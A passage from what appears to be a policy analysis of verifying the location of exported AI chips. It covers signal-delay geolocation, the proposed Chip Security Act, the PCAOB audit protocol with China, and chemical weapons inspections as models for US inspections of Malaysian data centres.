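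The "high" rating also seems generous. A courier could fly from Shenzhen to Malaysia with a chip in a suitcase and post it locally within 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established shipping company, but that would not help if the courier had already flown the chip to Malaysia. Smugglers could do this more easily with one chip than with 20 on the same day.

BIS staff don't enter the data centre, and tenants' records stay there. But an embassy is still collecting evidence in Malaysia for an American investigation, so BIS should get the Malaysian government's agreement first.

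### Estimating location from signal delay

A chip's distance can be limited by timing how quickly it answers a message. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip an attestation request and measures the time until the signed answer arrives. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Since the signal has to go there and back:

Maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

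A round trip of 10 milliseconds over fibre therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign, and these delays can only make it seem farther away than it is. A radio link through the air could raise the limit to about 1,500 km.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away and Shenzhen about 2,600 km, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond by fibre. A response within 10 milliseconds would rule out both places. The same response time to a server in Bangkok would not rule out China, because the southern tip of Yunnan is only about 830 km away. BIS would need a response in less than 8.3 milliseconds to rule it out.

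Signal delay is much too coarse to identify the building a chip is in. Johor Bahru lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, so moving a chip from one to the other would barely change its response time. The method works best for establishing that a chip is not in China, which is what BIS cares about most.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fibre and fast connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This works if BIS bases its response-time limit on ordinary internet traffic. If legitimate data centres in Malaysia often took 30 milliseconds to respond, BIS might accept that figure, and a chip in Shenzhen with a direct line could pass. It could not pass a 10-millisecond limit, however good the line was. BIS could use the 10-millisecond limit without accusing honest operators by sending many messages and counting only the fastest response.

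A smuggler could still pass the check by taking over a landmark server or by using an extracted private key near one, but Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective. They cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. That would be at most about 3 percent of BIS's 2027 budget request, and they expect chip manufacturers to do this work. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

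The method works only for chips that are switched on and connected, so it would not have located the Megaspeed equipment that Nvidia's team found in boxes. It also cannot show who is renting a chip, because a chip near Johor Bahru responds equally fast whether the tenant is a Malaysian bank or a company in Shanghai. Avellar and Grunewald would use it as a first warning, followed by video or a visit when a chip responds too slowly or not at all.

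A host that objects to foreign officials may find location checks that use signals between chips and landmark servers far easier to accept than an inspection. China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 chip shows that the signals can cause a different kind of distrust. Publishing the software and letting the host run its own landmark server could reassure a government like Malaysia's, provided BIS kept at least one server under its own control.

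### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking, but the Chip Security Act was not yet law on 8 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

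The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that names the Chip Security Act among the measures. Both chambers still had to pass the final bill, and the president had to sign it.

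Under the June version, though the December wording may differ, the Secretary of Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The mechanism could be a periodic on-site audit, a declaration by a reliable company, a measurement of signal delay or another convincing method. The Secretary could choose different methods for different countries and companies.

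The declaration option favours American cloud companies. They could vouch for chips they continuously control. A Malaysian operator could do so only if the Secretary had found it reliable, and would otherwise have to accept an audit or some kind of signal.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version of the bill because "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which gives operators time to hide things. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and it also applies to the June version, which still uses "periodic". BIS could still require random dates in its regulations. The bill also doesn't specify who would do the audits, and it gives American officials no right to enter, so a host government's consent would matter as much as before.

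The June version would also help inspectors more directly by letting BIS record each chip's location and current end user, and require companies to supply that information. This would give BIS much of the inventory it now lacks. BIS would also have to explain how the rules apply in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws. It could recommend easier export rules for chips with these mechanisms, which would give host governments a reason to cooperate.

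The bill covers rentals less well. In the June version, the Secretary would study how to detect chips that someone had illegally "diverted or accessed", but the methods that companies must adopt need only detect diversion. An operator could meet the requirement while renting 8,000 chips to an undeclared Chinese tenant.

The chip industry and China both object to the bill. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that Beijing had denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill.

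### American audit inspectors in China and Hong Kong

China has already let American inspectors examine sensitive records, after refusing for more than a decade on grounds of sovereignty and state secrets. The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. China might raise similar objections in a dispute over a data centre.

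The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, an American law passed in December 2020, provided for a ban on trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. About 200 companies risked losing their American listings.

On 26 August 2022 the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB said it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and that its staff would see complete audit papers and could interview the auditors. The Chinese regulator emphasised that the papers would come through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. The two descriptions are compatible, and each government could present the deal at home as a success.

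More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access, which removed the immediate threat of delisting. In May 2023 it reported deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. Those findings are much better evidence of real access than a count of completed end-use checks, because inspectors who see only what the host chooses rarely find so many problems.

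BIS could copy several features of the protocol. The PCAOB chose its own sample, published its findings and had a clear standard for deciding whether access was complete. Its inspectors could also view certain personal data without keeping a copy, and BIS could treat names in operating logs the same way. The protocol was not a treaty, so the United States and Malaysia could make a similar arrangement without one.

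A threat like delisting would be harder for BIS to make against China. China badly wanted its companies to keep their American listings, but it wants its data centres to use Chinese chips, and BIS already restricts the best American ones. Malaysia is closer to China's position in 2022, since its data centres would struggle without Nvidia's chips.

Audit papers are also easier to inspect than a data centre, because the firms could bring them to Hong Kong, whereas servers have to stay where they are. Companies with the most to hide may leave to avoid inspection. Two weeks before the protocol, five large Chinese state-owned companies announced plans to delist from New York. A tenant that fears inspection can move to another data centre far more easily than an oil company can give up its listing.

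China's regulator said the protocol applied equally to both countries, so Chinese officials could ask to inspect audit firms in the United States. BIS offers no such right in return for its end-use checks.

### Chemical weapons inspectors in the United States

The United States admits foreign inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to its own factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. BIS leads the team that receives and escorts them at most private chemical plants, so it knows from experience what a host wants from a visiting inspector.

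Under a 1998 law, American officials first ask the plant's owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, they can ask a judge for an administrative search warrant. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The treaty does not override the owner's constitutional protection against warrantless searches.

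The US president can also refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate insisted before ratification that no chemical sample would go to a laboratory abroad. Many arms control experts criticised these limits because other countries could copy them. If Malaysia asked to escort BIS officers and keep all operating logs in the country, it would be seeking much the same treatment.

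The convention also shows that a host can protect its interests without long notice. Its inspectors give 48 hours' notice for some plants and five days for many others, while BIS allows up to 60 days to arrange and carry out a post-shipment verification. If Malaysia and BIS agreed in advance on escorts, records and copying, they would have little left to negotiate before each visit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention differs from BIS inspection mainly in being a treaty with more than 190 members, all of which accept inspections. A country that admits inspectors knows that rival members must admit them too. The inspectors work for an international organisation, and a country can reject individual inspectors in advance. A BIS officer works for the government that wrote the export rules, and can help prosecute the operator. Malaysia has no treaty duty to admit that officer and no right to inspect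 data centres in Virginia.

The warrant system would not transfer automatically to Malaysia either. A Malaysian court could hardly order an operator to admit inspectors merely because the operator may have broken American law. Malaysia would need a law that let its own officials inspect data centres and share the results with BIS. The disclosure law that Johari has proposed would be an obvious place for this power. Officials would first ask for the operator's consent and, if it refused, seek a Malaysian warrant.
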